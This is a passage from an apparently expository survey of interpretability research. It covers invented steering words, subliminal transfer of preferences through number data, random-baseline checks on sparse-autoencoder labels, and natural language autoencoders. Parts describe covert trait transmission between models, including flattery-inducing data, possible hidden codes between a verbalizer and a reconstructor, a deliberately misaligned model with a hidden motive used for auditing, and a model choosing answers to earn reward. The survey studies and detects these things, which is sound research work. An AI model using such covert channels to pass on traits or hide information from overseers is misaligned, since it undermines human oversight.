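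Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found another gap between using a word and understanding it. In a pilot study, they tested whether two small Qwen models could recognise the behaviour a new word stood for in examples they had not seen. The models failed in 11 of 12 cases when the word had been trained only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer". They almost always passed when it had been trained through direct questions, such as whether a text showed the behaviour. A word may therefore reliably change a model's answers even if the model can't recognise the behaviour in other texts.

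In other cases the model's description is ordinary and accurate. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) taught Mistral 7B two new words, one for short answers and one for answers suited to children. The words closed 95.5 and 69.2 percent of the gap, respectively. The model's synonyms included "brief" and "succinct" for the short-answer word, and "childlike" and "simple" for the other. It also produced the non-words "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", which Park and colleagues attribute to failed attempts to write the new token.

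All these behaviours are human concepts, so the experiments mostly show that a model can attach a familiar behaviour to an unfamiliar embedding. Another word in the study by Hewitt and colleagues comes closer to a machine concept. It stood for answers to which a Gemini model gave a higher probability than to a reference answer, a property that readers can't see directly. With the word, 67 percent of Gemma's answers had this property, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Brevity may explain part of this success, because 63 percent of the answers were also short. But it can't explain all of it, because when the researchers also asked for more numbers, only 4 percent of the answers were short and the word still did better than the examples, by 24 percent to 11 percent.

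### "Give me a lack answer"

The study's best-known result came from an informal trial in which Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and on that basis offered "no", "lack", "absence" and seven others. The etymology was made up, since the token was new.

When Hewitt and colleagues added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, it named three ingredients and ended with "Repeat." The effect carried over to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems to people unrelated to another word but has a similar effect on models.

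They report no test with people, so "machine-only" is their judgement. A person asked for "a lack answer" might well guess that the answer should lack something, and keep it short. Testing this would mean asking people the same questions with and without the phrase and comparing the length of their replies.

The claim also needs a random baseline, in this case a set of arbitrary nouns in the same position. The study contains a partial one, because Gemma suggested other synonyms for the single-sentence word in the later, systematic experiment:

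| Request | Average sentences in Gemma's reply |
|---|---|
| No extra request | 42.9 |
| "a record answer" | 42.8 |
| "a citation answer" | 37.1 |
| "a declaration answer" | 21.5 |
| "a text answer" | 17.7 |
| "a lack answer" | 15.8 |
| "an assertion answer" | 13.1 |
| "a statement answer" | 7.0 |

"Record" had no effect, so an unexpected noun is not enough to shorten a reply. But "text", which hardly suggests brevity either, shortened replies almost as much as "lack". Many nouns might do the same, which would make "lack" less special than it looks. Gemma proposed all the words in the table as synonyms, so they are not a random sample.

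The transfer to Gemini is also limited evidence, because Google makes both models and they may share training data or methods. Testing models from other companies would show whether the association is common among language models or specific to Google's.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through data that never mention it. They called this subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download:

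1. Instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal.
2. Have the teacher continue 30,000 sequences of numbers.
3. Remove badly formatted answers and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a second copy, the student, on these numbers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal, without mentioning the teacher's.

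The control was another student trained on numbers from a model that had received no such instruction. Any general effect of training on numbers would show up in both students.

The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, where it was stronger for politicians than for animals. The student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student. But students trained on numbers from teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B.

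Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Sequences of one-digit numbers transmitted them more strongly than sequences of three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to carry less information.

Other studies have found more channels. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in eight new fine-tuning tasks. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) passed a trait to a student model using only the scores that a judging model gave the student's answers, though this worked only for some traits and students.

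### Can anyone read the preference in the data?

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's number sequences from the control's. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A person reading the numbers would presumably do no better.

It would be wrong to conclude that the preference leaves almost no trace in the numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered it by searching for the instruction under which the original model would best predict the data. For an instruction s, the expected loss is

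loss(s) = a constant + the average divergence between the teacher's predictions and the model's predictions under s

The divergence is zero when the predictions match, so the teacher's own instruction gives the lowest possible loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, the loss on the numbers was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's instruction. The classifier had therefore probably missed a pattern that the model can detect, much as the linear probes missed the colours of Othello discs.

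Hu and colleagues could not try every possible instruction, so they extended the idea of self-verbalization. They trained 128 new embeddings to stand in for the instruction while keeping the model frozen. They then prompted the model to put those embeddings into words, and kept the sentences that best predicted the numbers. The resulting text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. For comparison, they gave another model, GPT-5.4-mini, examples from the data and the scores of its earlier guesses, and it named the animal in none of 20 runs.

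The method also recovered preferences from data that had barely changed the student, including data from two Llama models. So when subliminal learning fails, the signal may still be in the data.

### What the transfer depends on

Subliminal learning works most consistently when teacher and student start as copies of the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. They compared a model's activations under an instruction such as "You love cats" with its activations under a neutral one, and averaged the difference:

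v = average of (activation with the instruction − activation without it)

Adding v to the activations of a model that had no instruction was enough to make its numbers pass on the preference. Keeping the instruction but removing v almost eliminated the transfer. Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v, and undoing the shift along that direction removed more than half of the effect.

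A direction that represents cats might also make the digit 7 slightly more likely. A student with the same parameters could then fit a surplus of 7s by moving in that direction, and would come to prefer cats as a result. In a different model, the direction that favours 7s may have nothing to do with cats. The real side effects are subtler than a surplus of one digit, but Blank and colleagues found results consistent with this explanation. Directions from Qwen helped Qwen predict its own numbers, whereas directions from another model, OLMo, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's.

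Their account also helps explain why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding v never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by keeping its original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called rank. In one experiment, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9 percent of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 1 percent of answers at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 22 percent at rank 256. The effect disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters.

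It also depended on the standard text that precedes a conversation, which describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant. When Nief and colleagues removed this text after training, the 50 percent fell to 13. They traced most of the effect to what the model computes at the word "Qwen". A test that uses different opening text could therefore miss a preference the student has acquired.

The word "artifact" in their title is somewhat too strong. When Hu and colleagues trained only the student's embeddings, instead of using LoRA on its layers, the effect became stronger and even appeared in the two Llama models that had hardly responded before. The effect depends on how one trains the student, but LoRA is not the only method that produces it.

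### Which signals could people learn to see?

People can hear the difference between dialects, and researchers use the matched-guise test to measure how they judge each other by it. Models probably learned to associate dialects with these judgments from human writing, so models from many companies are likely to do the same. Evaluators already had the concepts to describe this association but needed a better experiment to notice it.

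People could learn the effect of "lack" the way they learn slang, by seeing it used a few times. The word is plainly visible, and only its link to the length of the answer is surprising. Nobody has measured how surprising people find that link or how many models show it.

People are unlikely to learn to recognize a love of owls in a list of numbers, because the pattern depends on the parameters of a particular model. They can still learn what the numbers encode by having that model translate them, but the translations need checking because they can include made-up details. For example, Hu and colleagues recovered an instruction from data meant to make models flatter their users, and it also contained a remark about carbohydrates.

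Some hidden signals, however, affect more than one model. In the flattery experiment, the researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 real pairs of better and worse answers. They chose the pairs whose better answer gained the most probability when they told a small OLMo model to flatter. The selected pairs seem to have nothing to do with flattery, yet training on them also made four unrelated models more inclined to agree with their users.

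In all these experiments, the content of the signal is familiar, whether it is brevity, a favourite animal or a prejudice about speech, but people overlook how the input conveys it. The results are therefore good evidence that models respond to patterns readers miss, but they are not examples of concepts that people could not understand.

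## Control experiments on readable feature labels

A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, can learn tens of thousands of features. That is too many for people to label by reading the texts that activate each one, so researchers have language models write the labels and other language models grade them. A high grade means that the label predicts when the feature is active. Researchers have often also taken it to mean that the feature is a distinction the model being studied has learned. Control experiments check this inference by grading labels for features that cannot reflect anything a model learned, such as random directions or the features of an untrained network.

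### How language models write and grade labels

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the usual procedure into three stages. A language model describes a feature, a test measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity, and researchers average the results over many features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version:

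1. Give GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activate the feature most, and ask for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
2. Collect 50 passages that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random passages that do not activate it.
3. Show the description to a separate GPT-4o-mini and ask which of the 100 passages activate the feature.

The grade is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 0.5. Researchers call this kind of test detection. In fuzzing, the grader sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023, the grader predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the grade is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. A later system from the research group EleutherAI cut the cost about 150-fold by using detection and open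 models.

### When the strongest examples mislead

Suppose that a feature is active on 400 of the 10,000 tokens in a collection. The 20 tokens that activate it most strongly are all percentages, so the analyst labels it "percentages". These are the full counts:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Anything else | 300 | 9,575 | 9,875 |
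| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

As a detector of percentages, the feature has

precision = 100/400 = 25%

recall = 100/125 = 80%

The feature activates on most percentages, but three out of four of its activations are on something else. An analyst who sees only the 20 top-activating examples will think the label is perfect.

The grade depends on which tokens go into the test. Suppose a test uses 20 active tokens and 20 random inactive ones. If the active tokens are the 20 strongest, the label is right on essentially all 40. If they are a random 20 of the 400 active tokens, the label fits only about five of them, and the grade falls to 25/40, or 62.5 percent. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studies a detection test that compares the strongest examples with random inactive ones, which gives the higher grade.

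A label can also be too broad. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature of the model Qwen3-4B that the website Neuronpedia described as detecting negative contractions with "n't". The feature was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". Every passage that activates the feature fits the broad label, so collecting more of them would not expose the mistake. Random inactive passages are not much help either, because few of them contain "won't".

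SAGE looks for such mistakes by having a language model propose several labels, write new texts to test each one, and revise the labels based on how active the feature was. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, texts written to fit SAGE's labels had a success rate of 0.67 at activating the feature, compared with 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels. The two sets of labels differed much less in how well they predicted activity on existing text, at 0.68 against 0.52. In layer 11 of Qwen3-4B, both sets predicted existing text equally well, at 0.65, but SAGE's did better on new texts, at 0.23 against 0.12, though that is still low for labels that had already gone through several rounds of testing. The study tested only ten features per layer.

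### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Before sparse autoencoders became popular, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, showed how misleading the examples that most activate a neuron can be. The paper studied individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of BERT's activations. For each neuron, annotators looked for a pattern in the sentences that activated it most in several datasets. Neuron 221 seemed to encode a single, simple concept on one dataset and a different concept on another.

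They found the same effect in weighted sums of several neurons' activations. A readable pattern in the strongest examples from one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction in BERT represents only one concept.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two explanations. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, which limits the sentences that can appear at the far end of a direction.

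The four number words from the toy example can reproduce the effect. Suppose we score each activation along an arbitrary direction, (1, 1), by adding its two coordinates. The percentages score 8 and 7, the sums of money 4 and 3, and the verb "rose" −5. The top examples are then all percentages in a collection with plenty of them, but all sums of money in a collection with none. Analysts using these two collections would confidently give the same arbitrary direction different labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore advise testing labels on several datasets.

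### Features of untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to improve on single neurons, which are often active in many unrelated contexts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high grades for their features depend on the model having learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters:

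- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- two versions with random parameters on the same scale as the trained ones, one of which kept the trained embeddings
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token

The researchers graded labels for 100 features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, labels for the trained network scored clearly higher. An earlier study of a one-layer model had also found a clear difference.

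The control suggests that the high grades come from each word having a fixed embedding. Even in a network with random parameters, the word "file" has the same embedding each time, so it produces similar activations. A sparse autoencoder can then learn a feature for "file", and a language model will easily write a label that predicts when the feature is active. Giving "file" a different embedding at each occurrence removes this regularity, and the grades fall to chance.

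Heap and colleagues also show that a random layer need not destroy structure that is already in its input. Suppose that an embedding x is a sum of a few directions d₁, d₂ and so on, with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. Multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

Multiplication changes the directions but not the strengths, so the result is still a sum of a few items that an autoencoder could find. Real layers also contain steps that are not simple multiplication, and in small simulations these sometimes seemed to make the data even sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

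They do not claim that trained and random networks contain the same features. A feature for "file" and a feature for sarcasm can have equally accurate labels, so an average grade does not distinguish them.

### Random parts in a sparse autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. They began with synthetic data whose true features they had chosen. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the data, a measure called explained variance, but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent of the features, and 99.9 percent in an easier setting.

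An autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly without learning any of the true features. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an autoencoder with the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) can rebuild both, although it has learned neither. It rebuilds (1, 0), for example, by adding half of (1, 1) to half of (1, −1). This takes two active features where one should be enough.

In the synthetic data, features activate independently, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this makes the task easier, so failing at it is more worrying. They also tried more structured synthetic data, and TopK again recovered features best. But its advantage disappeared on real activations, where its random baselines were competitive with the trained version.

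They built three such baselines. An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions while the encoder learns. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights while the decoder learns. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction change, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

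According to the study's summary, the baselines score 0.87 on label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They score 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing. The probing test picks the one feature that best predicts a property such as sentiment or language. The editing test replaces some feature values at "Paris" with values from "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

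No single baseline achieved all of these results. The table gives the scores for one kind of autoencoder, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder almost matches the fully trained one on probing but is much worse at editing. The soft-frozen decoder matches the fully trained one on editing but not on probing. Across models and layers, full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

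The baselines are also not fully random. A label predicts when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder learns freely in both decoder baselines. When the encoder itself was random, only about 30 percent of the features had a label accuracy above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder can learn directions too, because a similarity of 0.8 to the starting point allows a feature to turn by 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within that range of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all directions are close to 90 degrees apart, so a feature could turn to within about 53 degrees of any target, which is a similarity of 0.6. It would still be a poor copy of the true feature, but much closer to it than a random direction would be.

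A stricter version of the baseline partly addresses this objection. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the probing score was still 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68.

Two other sets of editing results, from layer 19 of Gemma and from Llama-3-8B, are weak evidence either way. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The fully trained autoencoders scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, and one baseline on Llama that reconstructed nothing still scored 0.49. The baselines came close mainly because the trained autoencoders barely worked.

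Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of autoencoder train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

### How stable the grades are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how much label scores vary by chance by grading the same autoencoder five times with different random choices. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so two single scores would have to differ by at least 0.016 to count as different. If the noise was similar in the study by Korznikov and colleagues, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 was real but small. Other measures in the same benchmark were less reliable. Two declined as the autoencoder trained, which would imply that training made it worse.

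The averages are much more stable than the grades of individual features. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the grading while changing one part of the procedure at a time, and calculated

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

If grades have a variance of 0.03 between features and 0.01 between repeated grades of one feature, reliability is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. When they changed only the random choice of activating examples, reliability for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. For simulation, it was slightly below zero in both. The ten features with the best grades in one run overlapped with the top ten in another little or no more than expected by chance.

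Rewording the labels mattered much less. Reliability then rose to between 0.82 and 0.93 for detection and simulation but stayed below 0.3 for fuzzing, the main test Heap and colleagues used. They report similar results with detection.

The kind of autoencoder had little effect on the grades. For simulation in Pythia-160M, it accounted for less than 7 percent of the variance, while the random choice of examples accounted for 59 percent. Van der Ben and colleagues point out that grades may legitimately differ between collections, since a feature for computer code will do poorly on Wikipedia. But the grades also differed between two collections of general web text. The wording of the labels stayed similar even when their grades changed a great deal, so an analyst would not notice the problem by rereading them.

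### Comparisons that trained features win

Other studies compare trained features with random ones on different tests, and some find a large gap. One such test checks whether a feature responds to new text written to fit its label. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses features to examine predictions about clinical trials, adds a control by scoring each feature on passages written for a different feature's label. Sparse autoencoder features scored between 2 and 4 percent on these passages, while neurons and random directions scored between 36 and 66 percent because they are active on almost any text. A neuron's response to text written for its own label is therefore weak evidence that the label is right.

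*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses features to match terms that mean the same thing, for instance in two languages or two medical vocabularies. It compares an autoencoder's 131,072 trained features with the same number of random features. It scores each set by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct match among the candidates. The trained features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones on the biomedical tasks, and the random features did worse than the unprocessed activations on every task. The random features were an imperfect control because 11 percent of them were never active in the sample used to set them up.

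*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in the raw coordinates of three models and their untrained copies. An open-ended search with 200 attempts found none in the untrained copies of Qwen and Gemma. In the untrained copy of Mistral, it found one candidate, which was active on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

These results are compatible with the strong baselines of Korznikov and colleagues. A random list of directions involves no training, but a frozen decoder is paired with an encoder trained on real activations. Much of what makes features useful may be in the encoder.

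Longer training might also separate trained features from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5 percent of training, one autoencoder had nearly finished improving its reconstruction, while most of its directions had hardly moved. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured whether autoencoders with different random starting points learn the same features. On a small model trained on arithmetic, reconstruction had stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but features from different runs matched no better than random ones. The match kept improving for more than 1,000 further passes and ended at 2.44 times the random level. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports cases in which reconstruction looked complete but the features' similarity was within 1.5 percent of chance. Some of the autoencoders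 that lose to random baselines may therefore not have been trained for long enough. However, agreement between runs is not enough to show that trained features are better than random ones, because two autoencoders can agree on a feature that the language model never uses.

### Measuring how abstract a feature is

Since a single-word feature and an abstract one can have equally good labels, Heap and colleagues added a measure that tells some of them apart. They calculated how a feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

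entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the activity that falls on one token, p₂ the share on another, and so on. A feature that is active only on "file" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers encode more abstract distinctions. In the randomised models, it was lower and did not rise, a difference the label grades did not show. But the control, which used random embeddings, had high entropy throughout. A feature that tracks nothing can therefore be active on as wide a range of tokens as one that tracks an idea the tokens share.

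Entropy over tokens also misses features that depend on context but involve only one word, such as "bank" when it means the side of a river. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) instead measures how much each position in the text influences the feature and takes the entropy of those influences. If only the current token matters, the result is 0. If four positions matter equally, it is ln 4, or 1.39. Given one feature that depends on context and one that depends on a single token, the measure ranked them correctly 73 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It doesn't require a label or a language model to grade the label. A high value shows that a feature draws on several words, but the feature may be responding to their meaning or to something as simple as the distance since the last comma.

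### Grading features without a written label

A feature that follows a clear pattern may still get a low grade because the first language model described the pattern badly, or because the pattern is easy to recognise but hard to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore left out the label. Their main test is to pick the intruder from five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that does not. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

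Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features of a small model, SmolLM2, and were right 65 percent of the time. With the strongest activations, they were right 78 percent of the time. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features correlated with theirs at about 0.85, though Claude's were generally lower. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns people cannot see.

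A version that needs less compute measures whether passages that activate a feature have similar embeddings. It did little better than chance except on the strongest activations, and its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48. A feature often depends on one word in a passage, but the embedding reflects the whole passage.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether a feature means the same thing when it is weakly active as when it is strongly active. They gave Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the feature and asked it to find the one that did so at a different strength. If the feature only marked the presence of one concept, this would be impossible. Llama found a weak example among strong ones up to 51 percent of the time, but found a strong example among weak ones only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. If strength only measured the degree of some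 quality, the task should have been equally hard in both directions. A label such as "percentages" describes neither result because it leaves out strength.

Intruder tests still need a random baseline. The passages have marks on the tokens that activate the feature, so a feature for the word "file" would pass very easily. Heap and colleagues found such features in networks that had never been trained.

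## Written explanations of activations checked against the source text

Even a highly graded feature label describes only one feature on a long list. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an activation in a few sentences, without using such a list. Its description can include anything words can express, but it makes many separate claims. Readers can check the claims about the source text against that text, but they have no record of what the model planned or believed. Most of the evidence on verbalizers therefore comes from comparing their descriptions with the source text.

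### From activation to text and back

Researchers have no correct descriptions of activations on which to train a verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a paper from Anthropic, get around this by training a second language model, the reconstructor, to turn the description back into the activation. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder. Both start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to explain. Training repeats four steps:

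1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers take its activation h at one position, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a list of numbers, with h in the place of one token's embedding. It writes an explanation.
3. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and outputs its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the loss, which is the average of |h − ĥ|².

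The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error: it writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to the best reconstructions more likely. The researchers report progress as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

This is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 if it is always exactly right.

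The four number words from the toy example show what this score rewards, if we ignore that the real system first rescales every activation to length 1. The average of the four points is (5.5, 0), and each point is at a squared distance of 4.25 from it. If the explanation is "a percentage", the best reconstruction is (5.5, 2), with a squared error of 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25/4.25, or 0.94. "The number 9.6" leads to (6, 0) and a score of 0.06, and "a number" scores 0. Training would therefore push the verbalizer to distinguish percentages from sums of money, which the analyst who thinks in parts of speech failed to do. But if the verbalizer wrote "a recipe for soup" for every percentage and "a football match" for every sum of money, the score would also be 0.94 once the reconstructor had learned this code.

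Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires an explanation to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. Readability comes from how training begins. A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when it first receives an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore cut off texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the four or five features that a language model must be "thinking about" there. These summaries are guesses, since Claude saw the text but not the activation. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce the summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

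After this initial training, the explained variance was 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction, with a penalty for drifting from the style of the summaries, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the explanations became garbled while the score kept rising.

### Hidden codes and edited explanations

A verbalizer and a reconstructor trained together could develop a private code, for example by putting information into word order or punctuation. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. It fell more when explanations were shortened to two or three sentences or had contradictions removed, but these changes also remove information.

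*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar check on one publicly released autoencoder. When an unrelated model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction moved only 2.1 percent of the distance to the reconstruction from a different activation's explanation.

These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording. They would not detect the soup code, because translating a soup recipe into French does not change its subject.

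Editing an explanation tests whether its meaning has any connection with what the target model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the target model's activation at the line break:

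new activation = h + α|h| × Δ/|Δ|, where Δ = reconstruction of the edited text − reconstruction of the original text

and α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the couplet and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the successes were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

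Since the edited text contains the word "mouse", the push might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without mentioning odd numbers, odd answers became more common. A random push had less effect.

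Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief behind the choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading. The push may act like telling the model in the prompt that even numbers lose points. The activation would then influence the choice, but it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

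### English questions, Russian answers

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a message written entirely in English. One message that got a reply in Russian mentioned vodka. That word doesn't seem to explain the reply, because the explanations referred to Russian at positions before it, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language. The language of the reply appeared persistently, long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

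The model seemed to keep treating the user's real language as something other than English. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply mistakenly left untranslated. They later found training data matching this description.

This is the most convincing of the paper's cases, because the faulty data exist whether or not the explanations were accurate. The explanations did not mention the data, but they suggested where to look. One success is not enough to estimate how often following such leads turns up nothing.

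Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which an automated auditor investigated a deliberately misaligned model. The model had a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other interpretability tools. The improvement is large, but the auditors with autoencoders still failed at least 85 percent of the time.

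### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

Anthropic released natural language autoencoders for four open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how useful the autoencoders' explanations are and, separately, how many of the claims in them the source text supports.

Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged the explanations for usefulness and support. For usefulness, it answered questions about the source text after seeing only the explanation. Twelve classification tasks covered properties such as topic, sentiment, tense and whether a certain name appears. In a further task, the judge had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. For support, it saw both the text and the explanation, split the explanation into single claims and marked each as supported, contradicted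 or unsupported. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the hidden computation of the model being explained.

| Model explained | Classification correct (%) | Continuation correct (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Share of the explanation they take up (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
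| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 56.9 |

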